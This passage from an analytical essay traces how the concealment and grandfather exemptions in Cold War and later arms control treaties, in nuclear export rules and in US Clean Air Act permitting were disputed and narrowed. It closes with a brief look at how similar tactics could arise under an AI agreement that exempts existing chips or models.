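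Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this privacy made the exchanges candid. He said the Soviets would tolerate being addressed in almost any way in private, where the word "cheating" did come up, but reacted badly to the same accusation in public. Sidney Graybeal, his predecessor, said privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. He recalled that his Soviet counterpart preferred to handle the most sensitive questions in very small meetings.

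Privacy made it easier to back down in disputes over concealment. The Soviet Union could remove its net while maintaining that the agreement did not apply, and the United States could halve its shelters and still insist they had always been legal. Either step might have looked like an admission of a violation if taken publicly. But neither government had to accept an interpretation of "deliberate" or "current", so the settlements gave little guidance for the next dispute, apart from the understanding about silo shelters.

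The Soviets also cared about appearing equal. Buchheim said that compliance took up only a small fraction of the SCC's time, but that the Soviets insisted on roughly the same number of complaints from each side and would find a new one if they fell behind. Some Soviet complaints therefore deserve little weight. Graybeal thought the Soviets complained about 177 abandoned American launchers, some of which farmers and other private owners had bought, partly to keep the numbers even. He called the Minuteman shelters "the only real and legitimate Soviet concern". His judgment is persuasive because he had been the official responsible for answering that charge, and because Kissinger had made much the same distinction in 1975, calling some Soviet complaints frivolous but the one about the shelters a problem.

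Graybeal disagreed with one part of the American handling of the shelters, an offer in early 1975 to modify them as part of a wider arrangement that would also remove other ambiguities. He told the senators that it was a mistake to delay resolving one compliance issue until another was resolved, and that each should be settled on its merits. The offer may help explain why the United States took two more years to make the shelters smaller, though the published record doesn't establish this.

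Critics thought the quiet approach let the Soviet Union get away with too much. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, argued in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) that the Soviets exploited SALT I up to the limit of what was legal. In its view, American officials treated each case as a narrow legal question and missed what the cases together revealed about Soviet intentions. Small departures from an agreement could then add up because each was too minor or ambiguous to justify a confrontation.

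Senators at the 1979 hearing also worried about secrecy. Edmund Muskie complained that the public heard only that the two sides had resolved everything satisfactorily, and that people tend to believe a specific charge when nobody answers it specifically. John Glenn doubted that an administration that had spent heavily on promoting a treaty would want to report violations of it soon afterwards. Graybeal replied that a government that believed in a treaty had the strongest reason to raise problems early, before they undermined it. Congress could not easily check this claim because, as Glenn learned, it received the understandings reached in the SCC but not the minutes of the meetings where officials decided which suspicions to raise.

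The Defense Department conceded part of this in its 1976 paper, which it intended to make public, writing that keeping the facts to a small circle may have fed rumors and been "somewhat self-defeating". Ford noted on the proposal that it seemed all right to him and might answer responsible critics. When the government published a compliance paper in February 1978, the Soviet Union protested that this broke the SCC's privacy rule.

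The critics' charge of tolerated evasion is hard to sustain for the nets, because the Soviets removed the one over the silo, and the earlier ones either came down or hid things that SALT I did not limit. The charge is more plausible for the submarine hulls, where the Soviets appealed to past practice and the Americans dropped the subject. However, the practice that most clearly grew after the signing was the American use of Minuteman shelters, and the Soviet Union waited six years for a remedy.

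## How later treaties rewrote the exemption

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, repeats the 1972 exemption word for word. Article XV(3) bans "deliberate" concealment and again does not require changes to current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. The agreed statements and common understandings attached to the article are new, and they answer several questions the two sides had argued about in the SCC. The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said for some years that they would observe its limits.

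### SALT II: the old sentence with new limits

One agreed statement defines deliberate concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification. The test is therefore purpose, although mixed motives remain a problem. A ministry that roofs a dock against snow, knowing that the roof will also block a satellite's view, has not done so in order to impede verification.

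A practice with a wholly innocent purpose therefore needs no exemption. The attached statements don't settle whether the exemption protects an old practice meant partly to hide something, so both readings of the 1972 sentence remain possible.

Repeating the sentence probably moved the cut-off date. If "current" means current at signature, SALT II exempted practices that began in 1974, which were too new for the Interim Agreement's exemption. The covers over Soviet submarine hull sections might have gained protection this way. The drafters knew how to prevent this by setting a date, as they did for silos. SALT II forbids enlarging a silo by more than 32 percent of its "original" internal volume, and an agreed statement dates "original" to May 26, 1972, or to the day the silo became operational, if later. The parties also kept an agreed database of their weapons, but they set no date for "current"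 and made no record of practices.

Two of SALT II's common understandings narrow what a government can hide. One writes into the treaty the 1977 understanding against covering the silos of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with shelters that impede verification. This rule applies "in addition to" the obligations in Article XV(3). The exemption limits only "this obligation", meaning the ban on deliberate concealment, so it could not protect such a shelter. The other applies the concealment ban to missile testing, which answers the earlier Soviet claim that the agreement did not cover activities at test ranges. The treaty has a similarly specific rule on encrypting the data that missiles transmit in flight.

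SALT II also reduced what a satellite needed to see. The Interim Agreement had counted submarines under construction, but SALT II counts a new submarine's launchers only once the submarine has begun sea trials. Most other new weapons count once they leave the plant where they were finished. A roofed construction hall therefore does little to hide the number of weapons that count under the treaty. It can still hide a violation of Article IV(6), which forbids having more weapons under construction than a normal schedule would require.

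### Unintended impeding

The ABM Treaty had let the SCC discuss "unintended interference" with NTM. Article XVII of SALT II also lets it discuss "unintended impeding of verification by national technical means". Interference affects the satellite itself, for example when a radio transmitter accidentally jams it. Impeding affects what the satellite can see, for example when a roof blocks its view.

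The addition matters for practices with an innocent purpose. Suppose a shipyard extends a roof over an outdoor assembly area because rain keeps spoiling its welds. Under the agreed definition this isn't deliberate concealment, so the other government can't allege a violation. The SCC could already discuss ambiguous situations, but calling the roof one would cast doubt on the yard's compliance. Under the new heading, the other government can accept the explanation about the rain and still complain that it can no longer see the assembly area. The yard's government can then offer to roll the hulls outside once a month without admitting to hiding anything. In the dispute over the Minuteman shelters, by contrast, the Americans spent years defending their motives.

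The provision makes no exception for current practices, so the SCC could discuss a roof even if the exemption protected it. But the parties promised only to "consider" such questions, and a government that found every remedy too expensive could still keep its roof.

### The INF Treaty: opening the garages

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Its Article XII drops the word "deliberate" and bans any concealment that impedes verification by national technical means (NTM). The exemption drops the word "current" and the four activities listed in 1972. It allows cover and concealment "within a deployment area" as part of "normal training, maintenance and operations", and expressly includes environmental shelters.

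The INF ban omitted the word "deliberate", so it could apply to a tarpaulin whatever the reason for using it, and the exemption had to protect ordinary military activity. The 1972 exemption mainly covered shipyards, factories and building sites, while the INF exemption covered missile units in the field and left factories out. The INF Treaty let each side continuously monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans did this at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and the Soviets at Magna, Utah.

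"Normal" sets a different test from "current". A normal practice can be new, for example if a unit replaces its canvas covers with plastic ones. Even a long-standing practice can become abnormal, for example if a unit leaves its launchers covered for two months instead of its usual two days. The verifier has to know how missile units usually behave, but doesn't have to prove what a particular unit was doing on the day the treaty was signed.

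Soviet crews routinely kept mobile missiles in garages with sliding roofs. A photograph of a closed garage doesn't show whether it holds a missile, let alone which kind. The treaty let the garages stay but gave each side a right to display on request:

- Within six hours of a request, the owner had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at the base and bring the missiles on launchers fully into the open.
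- The roofs had to stay open and the missiles in place until twelve hours after the request.
- Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time.

Even an owner who used all six hours to prepare had to leave the missiles in view for another six hours. The verifier could time its request for when it expected daylight, a clear sky and a satellite overhead.

Display on request applied only at bases for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers, which the INF Treaty did not limit. The treaty probably singled out these bases because a closed garage there could have held a banned missile. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20s but could keep the longer-range SS-25, an intercontinental missile with outwardly similar stages.

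The right to request displays lasted until a treaty reducing strategic weapons took effect, but no longer than three years. The INF Treaty entered into force in June 1988, so the right expired in June 1991, about three and a half years before START I took effect in December 1994. But the exemption had no end date. This did little harm because the INF Treaty also required both sides to eliminate their deployment areas, the only places where the exemption applied. A treaty that limits an activity without abolishing it would not eliminate the exempt places in this way.

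*Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) cites Russian noncompliance as a key factor in the American withdrawal and dates the treaty's end to August 2, 2019. The dispute was about a ground-launched cruise missile, not about garages or camouflage.

### The CFE Treaty: normal practice without a map

The 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* adapted the INF wording to ordinary armies. It limited each Cold War bloc to 20,000 tanks and 20,000 artillery pieces, and also limited other equipment. Tank crews have to learn to hide their tanks from enemy aircraft, so an army can hardly promise never to do so. Article XV therefore bans concealment that impedes verification but exempts cover and concealment associated with normal training, maintenance or operations.

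Unlike the INF exemption, this one applies anywhere in the treaty's area. A tank under a net is exempt if the netting is normal, but the article doesn't define "normal" or say who decides. Article III uses a similar phrase. It leaves some equipment, such as tanks still in manufacture, out of the count if a state handles it in line with its "normal practices". However, a state that reports unusually high numbers of certain excluded equipment in more than two successive annual exchanges must explain them if another party asks. The concealment exemption has no such requirement, although one could have been useful when a unit kept an unusual amount of equipment under cover.

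The parties got access on the ground instead of an unobstructed view from above. They could carry out site and challenge inspections and watch the destruction of surplus weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022). The fact sheet describes friction over this access, not over the exemption. Russia found the inspections too intrusive and obstructed some of them. It suspended its participation in 2007 and formally withdrew in 2023.

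### START I: exempt places

The day after the INF signing, American and Soviet officials met in Washington to discuss a treaty on strategic weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987) records an American offer that went far beyond observation from above. Admiral John Howe proposed letting a Soviet inspector choose an American submarine and one of its missile tubes. The Americans would remove that missile and let the inspector check how many warheads it carried. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, called this excellent but worried that a country might add warheads to its missiles in a crisis.

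START I, signed in July 1991, gave both sides the right to inspect warheads on deployed missiles. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, even one in the open. Because inspectors could now check the warhead count, which mattered most, the negotiators could tolerate more cover at the bases.

Like the INF Treaty, START I bans concealment measures whether or not they are deliberate. At test ranges, the ban includes measures that "result in the concealment" of missiles, or of which missile belongs to which launcher. The corresponding understanding in SALT II covered measures "aimed at concealing" this link. Under START I, the Soviet Union could therefore no longer defend a net over a test launcher by proving that it was there for the weather.

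Article IX exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and environmental shelters for strategic weapons. The text does not include the words "current" or "normal". A verifier can determine whether a net is exempt by checking where it is, without investigating how long the unit has used nets or why.

This wording is easier to apply than the 1972 version, but it permits much more. A deployment area for road-mobile missiles could cover 125,000 square kilometers, nearly the size of England. Under the text, a crew inside that area could invent new camouflage specifically to defeat satellites without breaking the concealment ban. The exemption for environmental shelters also reversed SALT II's rule on shelters over silos, because it does not exclude them.

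START I compensated for this by strictly limiting what the cover could contain. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometers, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages there could not hold more launchers than the owner had declared. Even when the roofs were closed, satellite images could still show the maximum number of launchers the garages could hold.

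START I also renewed display on request and extended it to missile trains and bombers. Each side could make seven requests a year, but no more than two for the same base. The owner had to begin the display within twelve hours of the request, twice as long as the INF Treaty allowed, and continue it until eighteen hours after the request, so the guaranteed viewing time was again six hours. One request could cover up to 10 percent of the other side's deployed road-mobile launchers, so a government that used all seven requests on them could see at most 70 percent in a year.

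START I reused the 1972 formula in a less risky place. The treaty bans launchers for long-range ballistic missiles on ships other than submarines, then adds that this requires no changes in "current ballistic missile storage, transport, loading, or unloading practices". This allowed the United States to keep moving submarine missiles on specially equipped ships. The wording still doesn't set a date for "current", but it protects a few identifiable activities and is not attached to the concealment ban, so it does little to help anyone who wants to hide a launcher.

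The negotiators dropped exemptions for submarine tunnels. Article V forbids underground facilities that missile submarines can enter. Three such facilities that had been under construction in the Soviet Union prompted the ban, so Senator McClure's charge about berthing tunnels may have had some basis. Because the ban covers the structure itself, the parties don't have to argue about its purpose or whether berthing there is an established practice.

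### New START and what followed

New START, signed in April 2010, keeps most of this wording. Article X, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, again omits "deliberate" and exempts environmental shelters and cover at ICBM bases. It no longer mentions deployment areas, so, read literally, it removed the protection START I gave a mobile launcher camouflaged outside its base. This change may not have been meant to tighten the rule, because New START's main articles also lack START I's elaborate rules for deployment areas. The American government justified the remaining exemptions by arguing that a ban would disrupt normal operations.

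The articles of New START contain no right to display on request. They rely on inspections at bases and other facilities, and each side could make up to 18 a year. Article VIII partly replaces SALT II's provision on unintended impeding. A party that decides its own actions may create an ambiguous situation must take steps to increase confidence, for example by giving the other side information in advance. This duty is weak because it begins only when the party itself recognizes the ambiguity. Otherwise, the other side has to raise the problem in the treaty's consultative commission.

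Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. *The New START Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) reports that the two governments agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The exemption for cover at missile bases remained in the text for almost six years without inspections of what was under the cover.

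New START expired on February 5, 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported informal understanding that the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), there was no dialogue, and Washington had not taken up Moscow's offer to keep the main limits, because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September, a Kremlin spokesman complained that negotiations were overdue (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

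China has resisted President Trump's proposal for a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). In November the three countries' leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That agreement states a principle but does not replace New START's limits. The United States and Russia no longer have a nuclear arms control treaty in force, so neither owes the other a treaty duty to leave its missiles visible.

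None of the later exemptions is known to have caused a dispute like the one over the Minuteman shelters. This is only weak evidence that they worked better, because the consultative bodies usually met in private and SALT II never entered into force.

| Treaty | What it exempted | Limits on the exemption | Substitute access | Known disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | Current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices | No silo shelters that impede verification | No inspections; the SCC could discuss unintended impeding | Over encrypted test data, not the exemption |
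| INF (1987) | Cover that is part of normal training, maintenance and operations, including environmental shelters | Only within deployment areas, which the treaty abolished | Six displays a year for up to three years; inspections and factory monitoring for 13 years | Over a cruise missile, not the exemption |
| CFE (1990) | Cover that is part of normal training, maintenance or operations | Practice must be "normal"; no special zones | Site and challenge inspections | Over intrusive inspections, not the exemption |
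| START I (1991) | Cover at ICBM bases and in deployment areas; environmental shelters | Garage capacity limited to declared launchers | Seven displays a year; inspections, including warhead checks | None prominent over the exemption |
| New START (2010) | Cover at ICBM bases; environmental shelters | No general exemption for deployment areas | Up to 18 inspections a year, none after March 2020; no displays in the main articles | Over suspended inspections, not the exemption |

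## Exemptions for existing equipment: radars, reactors and power plants

Governments and companies have argued for years over which equipment is old enough to be grandfathered, often because nobody had recorded what existed or because the owner had rebuilt a radar or reactor so thoroughly that little of the original remained. In principle, grandfathering should still be easier to apply than a usual-practice exemption, because it depends on whether the equipment existed on the cut-off date.

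### Missing baselines

The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could deploy anti-missile radars and interceptors, but Article IV exempted those used for testing at "current or additionally agreed" test ranges. Shortly before the talks ended in 1972, the Americans gave the Soviet delegation a list of the ABM test ranges in both countries. The list did not include the Kamchatka peninsula, where Soviet long-range missiles landed after test flights. According to the 1979 compliance report printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Soviet delegation neither confirmed nor denied that the list was complete, but said national technical means would prevent any misunderstanding.

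In October 1975 the Soviet Union installed a new radar on Kamchatka, and the Americans identified it as an ABM radar. If Kamchatka was not a current range in 1972, the Soviets had opened a new one without American agreement. The Soviets answered that a range with radar equipment had existed there on the day the treaty was signed, and that they were prepared to consider it current. The claim was plausible because the site also had an older ABM radar.

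The Soviets had lost nothing by declining to comment on the list in 1972. They could claim Kamchatka later if they needed it, without revealing anything about it until then. The Americans did gain from the dispute, because the Soviets acknowledged that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan were their only ABM test ranges, and the two sides clarified how to establish others. This supplied the missing baseline several years late. It probably helped that the Americans saw no strategic importance in the radar's location and mainly wanted to set the record straight.

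A definition that only one side accepts is even less useful than a list that the other side ignores. The Interim Agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviets refused to define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger in volume than the largest light missile then in service. The Soviet delegation made clear that it disagreed, and the Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the light missile it replaced.

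The State Department conceded that the SS-19's size did not violate the agreement. The American definition of a heavy missile bound only the Americans, as did their statement about covered submarine facilities. Some officials' explanations had implied that the definition would control the problem, and Graybeal recalled being asked in Congress whether the missile at least violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". SALT II later set the boundary between light and heavy missiles by launch-weight and throw-weight, which is roughly the weight a missile can deliver. Its standard was the heaviest light missile in service in 1979, the SS-19.

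SALT II also had a numerical test for upgrades, but the two sides disagreed about the measurements. The treaty allowed each side one new type of intercontinental missile. A modernized missile did not count as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight and throw-weight changed by no more than 5 percent. The Soviets declared the SS-24 as their new type, then tested another missile, the SS-25, and called it a modernized SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. American intelligence found too many improvements for the SS-25 to qualify, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*. But the Soviets had deployed few SS-13s, and Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, reported that the United States knew less about them than about newer missiles. The Soviet government could therefore argue that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and so exaggerated the difference.

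The Soviet Union also appealed to past practice. By 1985 the United States was accusing it of keeping more than 2,504 missile launchers and heavy bombers, the number it had when it signed SALT II. The Soviet commissioner replied that some of the supposed bombers, known in the West as Bisons, were now tanker aircraft, and that the conversion followed "practice used before the signature of the SALT II Treaty". American intelligence agreed that the Soviets had converted a few Bisons but believed that the rest were still bombers. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) shows that American officials planned, six years after the signing, to have their commissioner ask the Soviets to describe the practice and explain what visible features distinguished a tanker from a bomber.

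The Americans also relied on an unrecorded baseline. According to the same document, they asked the Soviets to return to their June 1979 practices for encrypting missile test data. American analysts had studied those practices carefully, but the treaty contained no agreed description of them, so the Soviets could dispute what the practices had been.

The United States had more success when it volunteered evidence about the 177 abandoned launchers that the Soviets complained about in 1975. It argued they were exempt from the dismantling rules because they had all gone out of service by the end of 1966. It also gave the Soviets information showing that nobody could reactivate the launchers quickly, and the discussion ended within months.

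### Radars that replaced radars

Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred each side from deploying early-warning radars "in the future" except along the edge of its own territory and facing outward, because a large radar deep inside a country could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defense. The words "in the future" grandfathered existing radars, including two American ones on allied territory, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in northern England.

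In the 1980s the United States began to replace the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. The old radars used large fixed antennas and rotating dishes, while the new ones were phased arrays, flat walls of small antennas that steer a beam electronically and can follow many objects at once. These abilities make phased arrays much more useful for missile defense, so an agreed statement attached to the treaty banned large ones except for a few purposes. Early warning was one exception, but only where Article VI allowed it. The new radar at Thule began operating in 1987 and covered 240 degrees. Construction at Fylingdales began in 1989 on a radar with three faces, which would cover all 360 degrees.

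The United States argued in its defense that the treaty restricted new deployments but did not forbid modernizing existing radars. The British government agreed. In a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1986), Lord Trefgarne argued that the radar at Fylingdales predated the treaty, so both it and its planned modernization complied. He was right about the old radar, but the argument covers the new one only if a replacement counts as being as old as the radar it replaced. The SCC had reportedly accepted this idea for ABM radars in an agreement that remained secret, though early-warning radars were a separate category.

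The Soviet Union protested in July 1987 that the radar at Thule was a qualitatively new system outside American territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radar Warning System at Edge of World Angers Soviets, Eskimos*. The treaty's text supports this objection, because the United States had replaced a type of radar that the treaty restricted loosely with one it restricted tightly. The US Air Force had told Congress in April 1980 that it had decided against phased arrays at the two sites, partly because they might conflict with the treaty.

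Even the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed about the new radars. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, considered both probable violations, while Graybeal strongly defended them. The best argument for the radars is that they still gave early warning from the same places and were too far from the United States to help much in defending it. Reliable warning also makes both sides safer, so a ban on improving old radars would have been a strange aim for the treaty. This was a good reason to write an exception for modernization, but the negotiators had not written one.

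In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where there was no older radar to modernize. It was about 740 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet government claimed that it would track satellites, an exempt purpose, but it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars. Miller thought that the agreed statement contained a real loophole, but that accepting the Soviet reading would let either side build such radars all over its territory. In the SCC, the Soviets also argued that nobody could find a violation before the radar started operating. Under that rule, a government could finish a forbidden radar before anyone could object.

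Soviet officials privately knew that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal. The arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote in a note that it "indeed contradicts" Article VI of the ABM Treaty, because its antenna faced inward (Katayev, 1986). Eleven months later, six senior officials suggested trading it for the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues, 1987) proposed stopping work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States took similar steps and, as a last resort, removing the radar's equipment if both governments agreed to stay in the treaty for ten years. American delegates had instructions to reject any such exchange, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*.

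The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister and one of the six officials, told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Katayev's note shows that at least one official understood the problem almost three years before the speech.

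The proposed trade treated the radars at Krasnoyarsk, Thule and Fylingdales as equivalent, but the evidence of a violation was much stronger for Krasnoyarsk. Its location and direction were forbidden for an early-warning radar, and its design made it hard to believe the Soviet explanation that it was for tracking satellites. Everyone agreed on what the United States was building at Thule and Fylingdales, and why. The dispute there was over whether the treaty's phrase "deploy in the future" covered a new radar at an existing site.

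The two governments never settled that question. The United States agreed in 1990 to let Soviet experts visit both sites, but it kept the radars. It later planned to upgrade them again, this time for a national missile defense, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense and Early Warning Radars* warned that their legality might become controversial. The question became moot when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

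### Reactor sales under old commitments

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is an association of governments that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports. In 1992 its members agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states, unless those countries opened all their nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India and Pakistan had not done this. The rule exempts agreements made on or before April 3, 1992, or, for governments that joined later, before they joined. It also allows supplies that are essential for the safe operation of an existing facility if the IAEA inspects that facility.

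Russia relied on the safety exception to supply fuel to Tarapur, an American-built nuclear plant near Mumbai in operation since 1969. *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment* (Rice, 2000) describes the conditions President Vladimir Putin set in May 2000 for exports to countries without full inspections. In February 2001, the US State Department accused Russia of violating its commitments by shipping fuel to Tarapur, in a statement listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Suppliers Group [NSG] News*.

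In 2006 Russia announced that it would again supply fuel to Tarapur. Rediff's *Russia to supply N-fuel for Tarapur* (2006) quotes an unnamed Russian nuclear official as saying that the fuel would ensure the reactor's safe operation. In a briefing published by the Indian Embassy in Washington, an Indian official said that a shortage would have affected the plant's continued operation "under reliable and safe conditions". This explanation combines two needs, keeping the plant running and keeping it safe. Operators can shut down a reactor that is running out of fuel, so a shortage threatens the electricity supply more obviously than it threatens safety. If keeping a plant running counts as keeping it safe, the exception covers ordinary fuel deliveries for as long as the plant exists.

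Reporters asked the Indian official whether Russia could decide this alone or needed the NSG's approval. The official replied that Russia had notified the group and identified the clause. The United States had reservations but was not in a strong position to insist on a strict reading, because in July 2005 it had promised to seek changes to the NSG's rules so that India could buy fuel, as India's Ministry of External Affairs noted in *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006). The NSG gave India a waiver in 2008.

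China's reactor sales to Pakistan depended on the exemption for old agreements. China had already built a reactor at Chashma when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and it claimed that an existing agreement covered a second. The Arms Control Association's *Chinese-Pakistani Reactor Deal Moves Ahead* reports that, by several accounts, the group accepted this claim but intended to treat later sales differently. People who were present told the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that China had listed the goods it was committed to supplying and had said it did not intend to sell Pakistan any power reactors beyond those two.

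By 2010 China was preparing to build Chashma 3 and 4. When governments asked about the reactors at the NSG's annual meeting, Chinese officials replied that all exports would follow the guidelines. Many attendees took this as a hint that the old agreement covered the new reactors, but the State Department rejected that interpretation. China later said the sale was based on a 2003 contract, according to The Express Tribune's *Atomic body should address China-Pakistan deal*.

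A contract from 2003 would have been old enough, but it is hard to reconcile with the list from 2004. Either the contract did not yet commit China to building these reactors, or China left them off the list. The Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, described the 2003 agreement as previously unrevealed and pointed to later steps that would be surprising if the sale was already settled in 2003. Reports that a Chinese company had won the design work appeared in March 2009, and reports that Pakistan had ratified an agreement for China to finance 82 percent of the project followed in early 2010. The think tank is not a neutral source, because India is a rival of both countries, but the dates are specific enough to check.

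To prepare for such claims, NSG members had agreed in 2006 that anyone using the exemption would have to show documents, such as commercial contracts, according to Eurasia Review's *'Chinese Checkers' At The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The article cites Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, as saying that China replied in 2011 that it had informed the IAEA in 2004 of its plans to export more reactors to Pakistan. But a plan reported to the IAEA is not a contract with Pakistan, and the IAEA treats such declarations as confidential.

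The NSG decides by consensus and has no court, so the evidence mattered less than whether its members wanted a confrontation. Hibbs had predicted in a briefing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that some members would accept a grandfathering claim to avoid a long debate. China completed the sale, and Chashma 3 and 4 began operating in 2016 and 2017. China also agreed to supply Pakistan with a larger reactor, and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, found no sign that China had brought that deal to the NSG.

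### Power plants and routine maintenance

Claims about old equipment are easier to study in American air pollution law, which covers hundreds of power plants and has been litigated in public court records. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set emission standards for new plants. In 1977 Congress added a permit program, now called New Source Review, that requires new plants to install modern pollution controls. Existing plants were exempt until their owners modified them. The law defines a modification as any physical or operational change that increases emissions, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" from this definition.

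The exclusion is reasonable for a worn pump or a leaking pipe. But every part of a coal plant eventually wears out, so its owner could rebuild it piece by piece and never lose the exemption. A federal appeals court warned against this in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), holding that Congress had not meant to give existing plants "perpetual immunity".

The first major test of the word "routine" was *Wisconsin Electric Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990). The company wanted to spend almost $90 million renovating its Port Washington plant, whose five coal units dated from 1935 to 1950. The work included replacing steam drums, the large vessels that separate steam from water, and would keep the plant running until 2010, well beyond its planned retirement. The EPA considered the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work and decided that it was not routine. An appeals court agreed, but rejected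 the EPA's estimate of the plant's future emissions, which assumed that the renovated units would run continuously at full capacity.

In November 1999 the government sued seven electric companies for doing similar work without permits. The companies replied that everyone in the industry replaced such parts. Two trial judges disagreed in August 2003 about whether this mattered. In *United States v. Ohio Edison*, the judge looked mainly at how often an owner would do such work on a particular unit, and found that 11 projects costing about $136 million were not routine. In *United States v. Duke Energy*, the judge instead asked what was routine in the industry. The choice of test matters a lot because a boiler may need a certain part replaced only once in its life, which is rare for that boiler but common in an industry with a thousand boilers.

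The Supreme Court took up the Duke case in 2007, as *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, but decided a different question. Duke had carried out 29 projects that allowed its units to run for more hours a day, which could raise their annual emissions without raising their hourly rate. The Court held that the EPA could use annual emissions in the permit program, even though it used the hourly rate in an older program. An owner could no longer avoid the permit rules just by keeping the hourly rate the same.

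In 2003, the EPA tried to settle disputes over what counted as "routine" by setting a cost threshold. Its rule would have automatically exempted a replacement that cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole unit and met some other conditions. The threshold would have been easy to apply, but an owner could have done several such projects in turn. In *New York v. EPA* (2006), an appeals court struck down the rule because Congress had written "any physical change", which includes large replacements that fall below the threshold.

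Economists have studied whether these exemptions keep old plants running longer. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, analyzed 44 electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter rules for new plants made the utilities' equipment about three years older on average, but found no statistically significant effect of this aging on total emissions.

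Owners may also avoid improving a plant for fear of losing its exemption. List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, looked for this effect among manufacturing plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990. Permit rules were stricter in counties with worse air, so the researchers could compare similar plants under different rules. They found that stricter rules reduced modifications, but they found little evidence that the rules made dirty plants close sooner.

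In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram (2012) studied the wave of lawsuits by comparing investment at coal plants that were more and less vulnerable to enforcement, before and after the EPA became stricter. The more vulnerable plants reduced their capital spending, but their fuel efficiency and emissions did not clearly change. So a strict definition of "routine" stopped some rebuilding but did not make the air noticeably cleaner in the period they studied.

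These studies suggest that exempting old equipment prolongs its use, and that strictly policing upgrades does not necessarily lead owners to replace it. The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to treaties, because a utility weighs the cost of a new plant against the cost of pollution controls, while a government may keep an old radar it considers vital running at almost any cost.

Courts also gave the EPA advantages that no treaty partner had. They could order a company to hand over its maintenance records and, unlike the SCC, make binding decisions. Congress can change the Clean Air Act over a utility's objections, but amending a treaty normally requires the agreement of the government that benefits from the exemption. A treaty partner may also drop a good complaint because it has a similar exemption to protect. American regulators had judges and records and still spent decades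 arguing over the word "routine", which suggests that leaving "current" or "normal" undefined is even riskier in a treaty.

### Three recurring moves

Most of these disputes involve one of three tactics, each of which could also be used under an AI agreement that exempted existing chips or models. The first is to claim a baseline that nobody recorded. This works best when the party making the claim has the only good evidence, as the Soviets did about the SS-13. Asking for a list in advance helps only if a party loses something by leaving an item off. The American list of 1972 would have been more useful if any unlisted range had counted as new under the treaty. But such a rule gives each government a reason to list more than it has, so the other side needs a way to check the entries before the cut-off date.

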